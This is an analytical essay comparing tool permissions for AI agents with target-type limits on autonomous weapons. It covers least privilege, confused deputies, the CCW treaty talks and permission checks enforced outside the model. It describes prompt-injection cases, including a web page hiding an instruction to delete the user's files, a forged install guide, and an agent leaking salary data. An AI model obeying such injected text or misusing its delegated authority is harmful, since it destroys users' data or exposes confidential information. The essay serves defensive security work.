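# Least-privilege permissions for AI agents compared with target-type limits on autonomous weapons

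## Target limits on weapons and permissions for AI agents

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are software functions such as a mail search or a command line. Because no person chooses each individual action, people who worry about either kind of system tend to ask for limits set in advance. For weapons, some governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, want target-type limits, which confine autonomous weapons to stated classes of target, such as radars and warships. For agents, security engineers write permissions, which allow an agent only certain tools, resources or action types. Both kinds of limit name a category in advance and rule out everything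 else, but how similar they are in practice depends on how the two kinds of system work.

### How an autonomous weapon selects a target

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed, weight or radar return, and it applies force when the readings match a stored pattern, called the target profile. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence, and a landmine counts as one. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen.

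A ship's close-in defence gun is an example of a weapon limited by target type. Once the crew puts the gun in automatic mode, a radar tracks whatever approaches the ship. The gun fires at anything that matches its target profile, which describes the radar signature, speed and direction of an incoming missile. It fires without waiting for an order because a missile at that range leaves very little time to give one. A human operator watches and can cancel or suspend the attack.

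Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, developed the idea further in a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes. Moyes contrasts weapons that apply force to a "where and when", as artillery shells and most aircraft bombs do, with those that apply force to a "what". A commander who orders a bombing has judged that the target is at a certain place at a certain time, while one who relies on a target profile knows the profile, the area and the period of use, but not exactly where or when the weapon will apply force.

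A target profile can also differ from what its designers meant to hit. Moyes gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes under a weight of more than 10 kg. The designers had people in mind, but many other things weigh more than 10 kg. An anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kg has a narrower profile, because fewer things press that hard. However, a weapon with a narrower profile will not strike a real target whose readings fall slightly outside it. A crude profile can include things that are not targets. If a weapon responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general, and a commander releases it against enemy armour where civilians are also driving, the civilian vehicles fit the profile as well as the tanks do.

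A target-type limit is a rule about classes of object, and the weapon can apply it only through its target profile. Militaries already follow something close to such a limit by habit. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or fenced out, and almost always under live supervision. (Mines are the harmful exception.) These targets are military objectives by nature, meaning they are military in themselves. A truck or a bridge is normally civilian but can become a military objective by use, and an army may attack it only while it serves a military use. The ICRC wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons by type of target, roughly because a truck's legal status may change between activation and strike, while a warship's will not.

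Some existing weapons make the final target selection themselves, within parameters that designers or operators set in advance. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) cites anti-radar and anti-tank weapons, and long-range missiles that pick out one vessel from a group of ships.

### What an agent does, and what a permission allows

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides an AI agent into a language model, a set of tools and a context. The context is the accumulated text of the session, made up of the developer's instructions, the user's request, and every action and result so far. The agent runs in a loop. The software gives the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as sending an email to one address. The software runs the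 function, adds the result to the context and gives the updated context to the model.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The agent's tool calls might search the mail for the event's name, open the messages found and write the file. The model, rather than a programmer, puts this sequence together, based on the request and what it finds in the messages.

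The agent in this session needs permission only to search mail, open mail and write one file. An allowlist lists what the agent may do, and everything else is refused. If the list contains only those three actions, a tool call that would send a message or delete a folder fails, whatever led the model to produce it. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) gives a real example of an allowlist, for a session limited to summarising. It contains four tools: one reads, one fetches web pages, and two search and retrieve the agent's stored memory. A separate program blocks any other tool call before it runs.

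An allowlist reduces an agent's action space, which the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the tools, permissions and systems the agent can reach. It does not reduce the agent's autonomy, which the glossary defines as how independently the agent acts. An agent with four tools can still make hundreds of tool calls without pausing for approval.

### Least privilege, and the deputy who gets confused

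The principle for deciding what belongs on an allowlist is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder described it in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, as one of eight design principles for computers that many people share. They wrote that every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. They gave the military rule of "need-to-know" as an example.

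"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives the example of an airline's booking system. A human reservation agent can book and cancel for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

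The allowlist comes from another of the eight principles, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965. It says that access should be refused by default and granted only by permission. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves a needed item off an allowlist, a legitimate user is refused access and complains. But a dangerous item missing from a list of forbidden things may go unnoticed for a long time, because access to it still works. Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

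The least set of privileges an agent needs can be very small. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track faults. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says developers should tie permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's standing identity. It also says deployers should decide when an agent must obtain fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms should supply isolated environments for it to run in. OpenAI's guidance for organisations on agent security likewise recommends constraining authority "to the task at hand".

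Kim and colleagues describe a default far from this, in which agents have full access to every tool and all the data connected to them, at every step. This is over-privilege, which means that an agent holds or uses more permissions than the task needs.

Over-privilege does more harm under ambient authority, where permissions depend on who is acting and not on what they are doing. Most operating systems work this way. If an account may write to a file, a program running under that account may also write to it, and the system does not check what the write is for or who prompted it.

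*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what became the standard example of the consequences. About eleven years earlier, users at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, ran a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, and the engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

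Nobody had broken into the system, and the code had been correct until someone added the licence. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It acted partly on the user's authority and partly on its own, and a request to open a file didn't show which authority it relied on. This made the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing authority that it legitimately holds.

Least privilege alone would not have fixed this. If the engineers had narrowed the licence to the statistics file, the one file the compiler needed, the billing records would have been safe, but a user could still have named the statistics file and had the compiler overwrite it. Hardy reminds anyone trying other solutions of this problem. His own solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would hand over a token for the output file, and a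 user with no token for the billing file could not direct output there. Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro later generalised the point in a 2003 paper. According to the summary of that paper in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2016), confused deputies are inherent in systems that run on ambient authority.

### Prompt injection

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's idea of a program with two masters to agents that write code. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever web page, file or tool description the agent last retrieved. Attackers can try to redirect the agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, which is called prompt injection.

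In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent news, and the agent searches the web. An attacker with no access to the user's computer has published a page on the topic, with a hidden line telling the agent to delete all the user's files. The search result enters the model's context, and the agent's next tool call is a delete command on the user's machine. Conventional computers can defend against the equivalent attack by marking a region of memory as data and refusing to execute anything in it. A language model has no such marking, so it receives the user's request and the attacker's page as one stretch of text, any part of which can influence its output. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the vulnerability lies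 more in the structure of authority than in the malicious text, and that its severity grows with the authority the agent holds at that moment.

The attacker does not even need to write a command. In another example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks the agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it, and the agent finds and follows a forged guide. Developers cannot simply forbid agents to act on text they come across, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from doing so. Christodorescu and colleagues mention an agent that, while summarising a GitLab issue, sees that the issue depends on a second one and summarises both, which would please most users.

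An agent can also become a confused deputy without any injected text. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a company's agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee has used the agent's permissions. This case is closer to Hardy's compiler than the web-page attack is.

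Reviewing permissions one at a time can also miss the risks of combining them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that an agent may read an output, transform it, write it elsewhere and start another process, and that each permission in the chain can look harmless when reviewed alone.

### The two limits side by side

Several writers have come close to comparing agent permissions with target limits on weapons, and Burak Oktenli's essay for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy probably comes closest. He applies a familiar rule from agent security to weapons: permission should be checked outside the model. He also wants a system's freedom to act to depend on what it would be acting on. For example, it might gather sensor data unprompted but need a person's authorisation for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. His proposal varies the degree of human involvement,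 though, and does not limit the system to a closed list of target classes.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, starts from the other end, with military agents built on language models. Each tool call *a* receives a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1 for how irreversible it is, and the scores add up over the mission:

I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

Sahoo's scheme limits an agent's irreversible tool calls, whereas a target-type limit would restrict the kinds of target. When the total reaches a budget that the commander has set, the agent must stop and obtain new authorisation. If a separate measure of human control falls too low, software outside the agent reduces the tools it can use. Sahoo illustrates the scheme with a hypothetical surveillance mission by eight drones, so the figures are not test results.

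Other works touch on the pairing briefly. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes directives that a commander issues before a system goes out of contact, and considers them for both autonomous cyber defence and autonomous weapons. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) mentions agents' permissions and weapons' autonomy close together, without further discussion. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) suggests in a footnote that "autonomous agent" might be a better term than "autonomous weapon system", because the word "weapon" encourages an analogy with ordinary weapons.

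Nobody seems to have compared target-type limits directly with tool allowlists yet, so this comparison draws on two literatures that rarely cite each other.

| | Target-type limit on an autonomous weapon | Permissions for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **What the limit covers** | Classes of object that the weapon may strike. The ICRC lists missiles, military radars and warships as typical today. | Tools, resources and action types. The summarising session in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* has four tools. |
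| **Who sets it** | At present, designers and operators, as *Stop Saying "AI"* describes. The ICRC wants states to set it by treaty. | Developers and deployers, in the division of duties that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes. |
| **When they set it** | Before activation. The ICRC holds that users must judge every possible strike at that point. | Before a session or task. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* wants it to change as the task does. |
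| **What checks it** | Sensors and software that compare readings with the target profile, and in almost all current systems a human supervisor who can intervene. | Software that intercepts each tool call before it runs, in designs such as that of *Beyond Static Sandboxing*. |
| **Who tries to defeat it** | The enemy, through hacking, spoofing and deception, according to the ICRC. | Anyone who can place text where the agent will read it. Kim and colleagues mention websites and emails. |
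| **What harm remains inside it** | Strikes on unintended objects that fit the target profile, such as the civilian vehicles in the example from Article 36. | Permitted tool calls that serve an attacker's goal, and permissions that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* describes as innocuous singly and risky together. |

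## Why the Red Cross wants autonomous weapons limited to certain targets, and why some states refuse

When users activate an autonomous weapon, they don't know which object it will strike. The ICRC bases its proposal for target-type limits on this uncertainty in its October 2025 position paper, which it reissued that December with an executive summary.

### Judging every strike in advance

The laws of war place three main duties on people who plan or decide on an attack. Under the rule of distinction, they may attack only combatants and military objectives. Under proportionality, they may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, such as doing everything feasible to check the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The ICRC holds that only people can make these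 judgements, because the judgements depend on context and people remain accountable for them.

People have to make these judgements before they activate an autonomous weapon. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, even if the weapon fires much later. It supports this view with a 1996 treaty on mines, which applies several rules that usually govern attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

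This makes the user's task much larger. An officer ordering one bombardment assesses one attack, but the user of an autonomous weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make while active would be lawful, anywhere in the area and whatever triggers it. The user must also allow for changes that a person could reasonably foresee, such as civilians fleeing along a road that was empty at activation. A larger area or a longer operation brings more such changes. The ICRC concludes that nobody can make this assessment unless strict limits, including limits on the types of target, have already reduced the number of possible outcomes.

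### Four kinds of military objective

The ICRC would allow only types of target whose legal status will probably stay the same from activation to strike. Legally, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Any other object is civilian, and attacking it is unlawful.

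Tanks and warships are military objectives by nature. A hill can be one by location if holding it matters to the fighting. A bridge can be one by purpose, meaning the enemy's intended use of it, when enemy forces are about to cross it. A hotel is one by use while it houses troops.

An object's location, purpose and use can all change quickly, as when an army requisitions a civilian vehicle for one trip to the front. Purpose is the hardest of the three to judge in advance because it depends on the enemy's intentions, and the signs of those intentions are too varied to put into a target profile.

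The ICRC claims only that military objectives by nature carry a lower risk. A tank contributes to military action almost wherever it is, so it almost always meets the first half of the definition of a military objective. Whether it meets the second half depends on circumstances, because destroying a particular tank may offer no definite military advantage on a particular day.

The ICRC also prefers these targets for the practical reason that sensors can more easily distinguish them from civilian objects. It contrasts two weapons. One responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine, including its sonar return, shape and direction of travel, so a merchant ship is unlikely to set it off. The other is meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. It could easily strike civilians fleeing in similar trucks, because a truck's shape doesn't show who is using it.

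These two reasons are weaker in some cases. Suppose a commander watches soldiers board a group of trucks and activates a weapon against the trucks for ten minutes. The trucks will probably still be carrying soldiers when the weapon strikes, so their status is fairly stable. The weapon might still strike a similar truck that drives into the area, but if the area is closed and empty of civilians, that risk is small too. Here, tight limits on time and place seem to provide much of the protection that a target-type limit would. The ICRC regards it as "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure that targets outside the "by nature" class are military objectives, but it doesn't examine a case this favourable.

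The ICRC also wants limits on the duration, area and scale of an operation, a rule against using autonomous weapons where civilians are present, and human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off. A target-type limit could not replace these measures, because it doesn't control what is near the target. A military radar beside a block of flats is still a military objective by nature, but a strike on it could kill the people in the flats.

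### Why the ICRC proposes a ban for weapons that target people

The ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. No class of people has a legal status as stable as a warship's. Soldiers gain protection from attack as soon as they surrender or become defenceless through wounds or sickness, which can happen within seconds. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

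Whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities can depend on motive. In the ICRC's example, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants to sell them for personal gain, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing them to help the enemy. A sensor would record the same movements in both cases.

Surrender is no easier to recognise. Armies have no single agreed sign for it, and even the white flag means surrender to some states and a request to talk to others. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands might also look much like a soldier preparing to shoulder one. The ICRC adds that large numbers of such weapons could keep striking soldiers who are already wounded or surrendering. That might violate the rule against denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

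A state might answer that it would use these weapons only on a battlefield without civilians. This would remove the problem of the thief, but wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be there. The case for a ban on targeting people is therefore stronger than the case for limiting attacks on objects to those that are military "by nature", because the absence of civilians removes much more of the risk when the targets are objects.

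The ICRC also cites precedent. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but left anti-vehicle mines legal, and they banned lasers designed to blind people without stopping the development of lasers for use against equipment. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) expands on the risks outside war, warning that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire weapons that target people. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon acting on a target profile would be unlikely to meet that standard.

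### Rules for the target profile itself

A weapon can apply a target-type limit only through its target profile. In his 2019 paper for Article 36, Moyes argued that states should regulate target profiles themselves.

Every weapon that finds and strikes its own targets must have a profile, so the rules would cover mines, missile-defence systems and weapons not yet built.

This also avoids an old dispute about definitions. Some states distinguish "automatic" weapons, which they consider predictable, from "autonomous" weapons, and want to discuss only the autonomous ones. Germany had proposed a definition limited to futuristic systems that reason about a changing situation without pre-defined goals. Moyes thought this was too narrow for starting discussion but useful as a boundary within the rules. States could regulate all weapons that use target profiles and forbid those that create their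 own profiles.

His proposed rules would ban autonomous weapons that can change the conditions under which they apply force, those whose conditions people cannot effectively understand, and those that target people. Users of other autonomous weapons would have to understand them and control when, where and for how long they operate. In particular, a commander would need to know what besides the intended target fits the weapon's target profile.

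This basic structure is looser than the ICRC's proposal in one respect, because it has no closed list of permitted target classes. But it addresses a problem that a list leaves open, since a state could comply on paper with a rule allowing only military radars while using a profile so crude that a civilian radar also fits it. The ICRC covers part of this problem through its proposed ban on weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain.

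### Whether anyone can verify a target at activation

The ICRC assumes that the user can complete the legal assessment when activating the weapon. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, disputes this in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He examines the duty to verify targets under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war. The treaty requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

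Sari divides the duty to verify targets into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and individuation, which means identifying the particular person or object to be struck. He argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon will strike. When the user activates the weapon, they have chosen only a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain kind. They therefore cannot complete the verification then, and the duty continues until the weapon has identified a specific target.

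The proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so the user has to verify the target before assessing proportionality. If the user cannot finish verifying the target when activating the weapon, the user cannot finish the proportionality assessment then either.

Sari's four parts help to explain why confining weapons to military objectives by nature reduces, but doesn't eliminate, what remains to be verified after activation. For a class such as enemy warships, people can settle most of the legal question in advance, and the weapon then has to find a ship that belongs to the class. For trucks that soldiers may or may not be using, the legal question is still open when the weapon finds a truck.

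A supervisor could make the remaining checks if the weapon is slow enough for a person to follow and the communication link to it holds. Otherwise the weapon has to make them, and the ICRC insists that machines cannot take over legal judgements. On Sari's account, the supervision that the ICRC requests alongside the target-type limit therefore matters more than the ICRC's argument about activation suggests.

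### The case against new rules

Some states that oppose a binding treaty, including Russia and the United States, maintain that existing law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. At a meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that the laws of war already apply in full and that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

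The ICRC's own analysis gives this objection some support. According to the ICRC, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon against troop carriers, when civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it, is already launching an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful. An objecting state can therefore argue that a target-type limit would add nothing to the law in that case. It can also argue that the limit is too strict, because it would forbid commanders to use autonomous weapons in some lawful attacks on objects that are military objectives only because of how they are used.

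Another objection is about who should decide how much human control is enough. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Türkiye took a similar view in a statement that the United Nations transcribed on 4 September 2026. It accepted the negotiating text's references to human judgement and control on the understanding that they created no standards beyond existing law and did not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not want agreeing to the text to count as accepting that the text's rules already bound every state. It also opposed using the text as a step towards a binding treaty.

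States that want to fit human judgement to the context can reasonably argue that a fixed list of target classes decides too much before anyone knows the circumstances. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles leaves little time for a person to intervene, and there may be nothing civilian nearby. A weapon that circles over a town for hours raises different risks and gives a person more time to intervene.

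The objection about precision may be the most serious, because it concerns harm to civilians. Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons had large advantages and could significantly reduce the negative impact of force, but he gave no examples. Moyes, who wants restrictions, had already listed greater precision and less force among the advantages militaries see in weapons with target profiles. Suppose an army needs to stop trucks carrying ammunition, and an autonomous weapon could hit each truck with a small charge. If a treaty forbids this because trucks are not military objectives by nature, the army might bomb the road instead and do more damage to the surrounding area.

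### How the ICRC answers

The ICRC agrees that existing law imposes strict limits, and it derives most of its proposals from that law. But states disagree about what the law requires of autonomous weapons. A treaty would give them a common interpretation and clarify what weapons developers may build. The ICRC regards national legal reviews of new weapons as essential but insufficient, partly because a reviewer must predict how the weapon will behave, which is very difficult for some systems.

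The Red Cross also accepts that a treaty may restrict weapons that the general law would sometimes allow. It says states have done this before to balance a weapon's military usefulness against its humanitarian risks. A target-type limit would forbid some lawful attacks, as its critics complain, but it would still be worthwhile if it prevented enough unlawful strikes to justify ruling out the lawful ones.

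Precision depends on whether a weapon has chosen the right object as well as how accurately it hits. A small charge that destroys only one truck can still kill civilians inside it. The ICRC adds that features such as a sensor-based fuse don't in themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. If another feasible weapon would let a person intervene and reduce civilian harm, the law may require the commander to use that one.

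The limit would apply only to autonomous weapons, so the army could still use a guided missile against an ammunition truck that a person had picked out. It would lose the option of a precise attack when no person can pick out each truck, either because nobody knows exactly where the trucks are or because the strike must happen too quickly. Neither the ICRC's papers nor the Russian and Turkish statements give figures for how often this would happen, or for how many civilians a target-type limit would save.

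The ICRC argues that agreement would be easiest now, because militaries already keep close to this limit. Sari describes current practice similarly. His main example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed and more than twenty other states have adopted. He expects advances in AI to widen the range of targets and environments. The ICRC considers a treaty urgent because of this trend, but for a state that wants to develop those wider uses, the treaty would restrict future weapons much more than present ones.

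The ICRC's argument seems stronger where trucks carrying soldiers mix with trucks carrying civilians, because a target profile based on shape cannot distinguish them. The objecting states' argument is stronger where military trucks are isolated, the operation is short and no person could select each target in time. A rule could exempt those conditions, but commanders would then have to judge whether the conditions would last until the strike, and the ICRC wants to spare them that judgement.

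### What happened to the limit in the negotiating text

States have been discussing these proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a draft set of elements for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026.

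The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, had two provisions on targets. Under the first, states should ensure that users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting "the types of targets", the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It did not specify which types of target to allow. Under the second, states should confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects".

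The ICRC cites the second provision as a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the wording is less clear. The draft used the term "military object" without defining it. The usual legal term is "military objective", which includes a hotel full of troops. Both provisions also appeared in a list of measures that states "should" take, and the group had agreed that nothing was final until everything was. The draft did not ban weapons that target people.

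The draft of July 2026 no longer contained the restriction to military objects. The ICRC objected in its August working paper and proposed a replacement: "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." It also proposed a ban on weapons whose target profile represents people and on weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. Even so, it urged states to adopt the draft and start treaty negotiations from it, partly because it still prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires.

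The expert group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September and described its main changes. He did not mention restoring the target-type limit. He had removed another paragraph, which Austria's delegate said dealt with manufacturing and other issues. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had.

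The next day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that a system can still count as a lethal autonomous weapon if people choose a category of target and the system decides which objects within it to engage. The chair distinguished this from a case in which people have themselves identified a particular enemy formation. A state therefore cannot take a weapon outside the definition just by restricting it to warships, because the weapon would still select the individual ships.

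The group adopted its report by consensus among 128 countries, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that the report had lost important paragraphs. Austria still wanted states to negotiate a protocol based on the text.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

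Many governments agreed with Austria. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW. Shortly before the Review Conference, the coalition, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch said that states could now adopt a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

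The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without that mandate. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), states agreed to continue work for another two years. Anews also reported that an expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could include a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference president said participants had settled on "develop".

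According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel were among the states that opposed binding commitments, while nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty quickly. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Anews reported that the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

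The ICRC can press for the "by nature" restriction again in the new expert group. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block it.

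## The case for permissions enforced outside the model

A company that deploys an AI agent can limit what the agent does without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty. It could write the limits into the model's instructions, or train the model to respect them. Security engineers argue that these measures aren't enough, because a model can misread a request or follow instructions written by an attacker. They want a separate program to check each tool call before it runs and block any call the permissions don't allow.

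### Why the check belongs outside the model

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Websites used to paste visitors' text directly into database queries, so a visitor who typed a command could get the database to run it. Programmers solved the problem by changing how queries were built, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. They fixed the structure of the query before adding the visitor's text, which the database then treated only as data.

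This repair relies on the formal grammar of database queries. Ordinary language has no equivalent, so language models can't use it. Developers can add warnings to the prompt, put markers around untrusted text or use a second model to look for attacks. These defences stop many attacks but can't be guaranteed to stop them all. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to let almost no attacks through. Attackers who adapted to the defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

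A program outside the model can enforce permissions without recognising an attack. It compares a function's name and arguments with the permissions, and the persuasiveness of the attacker's text doesn't affect that comparison. Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor and trace the idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Its task is also easier than that of the software in an autonomous weapon, which must infer from sensor readings whether an object belongs to a permitted class.

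*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested external permission checks on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, using simulated tasks in which the material the models read contained an attacker's instructions. The smaller model attempted the attacker's tool call in 64% of episodes and the larger one in 84%. A checking program that allowed only calls tied to the user's task let the attack through in 1.3% and 7.7% of episodes, respectively.

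The alternatives had mixed results. A warning in the prompt reduced the share of episodes in which the model obeyed the attacker from 67% to 65% for the smaller model and from 86% to 55% for the larger one. Marking untrusted text and using a second model to look for attacks reduced it to 12% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger one. With the larger model, this combination did better than the checking program. However, the attacks did not adapt to the defences, and detectors tend to look best under those conditions.

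Developers could also label each tool with how much authority it carries. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent could finish a task with either ordinary or more powerful tools, and the first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. The labels often delayed the agent's switch to a more powerful tool without preventing it. They worked better alongside an instruction to use the least privilege. The paper recommends labels as a complement to enforcement outside the model, not a substitute for it.

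### Five levels at which developers can set permissions

A developer can limit an agent at five levels, separately or together.

At the broadest level, permissions control which tools the agent can see. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the visible tools as the agent's standing authority, and argues that risky tools should appear only when the task requires them and the agent is authorised to use them. For example, an agent that summarises unread emails might see tools for searching and opening mail but not for sending it.

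A developer can also give an agent only the tools that its current step needs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that calculates a total cost and then emails the result. During the calculation, the agent should have access to the calculator but not to email, so that an attacker's text reaching the model during that step can't make it send a message.

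The next level limits a tool's arguments. A permission might allow an agent to send money, but only to the landlord's account and only up to the amount of the rent.

Permissions can also cover the data an agent receives. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a user's full profile with one long-lived agent and creating a temporary agent for each task. A filter between them passes on only the data that the task needs. For a trip to Paris, the temporary agent that looks for flights could receive the travel dates but not the user's credit card number.

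The last level is the authority that sub-agents inherit. An agent that delegates work to other agents should pass on no more authority than it has. A travel assistant that can read a calendar and make payments could create a sub-agent to compare hotels without giving it either power. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that sub-agents may have their own credentials and memories, which makes it easier for authority to drift.

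Checking a tool call's arguments seems to add a great deal of protection. Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 variants of attacks that would cause unauthorised effects against four versions of their checking program. A plain allowlist of tools would let through 27, because attackers can often misuse a tool that the task needs. Simple argument checks would let through 18, since attackers can get past them by, for instance, adding their own address to a list of recipients or writing a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. More careful checks would let through 6. The strictest version, which tied calls to the user's task and restricted where confidential data could go, would let through only one.

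### How Progent sets and checks permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) describes a system that sets permissions on tools and their arguments and changes those permissions as a task proceeds. The system comes with a formal guarantee, and several other groups have tested it.

The permissions in force at any moment make up a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule has this form:

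allow or forbid [tool] when {conditions on the arguments}, fallback [response]

One rule might allow the agent to post a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, when the recipient is "alice". Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list, or match a text pattern, and a developer can join them with "and", "or" and "not". When Progent blocks a call, the fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. By default, Progent returns a message with an explanation of the refusal and an instruction to try another way of finishing the user's task.

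When the agent requests a tool call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, applying those that forbid calls before those that allow them. If one rule allows emails to everyone in a company and another forbids emails to its press office, an email to the press office is blocked. Progent also refuses any call that matches no rule, a default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

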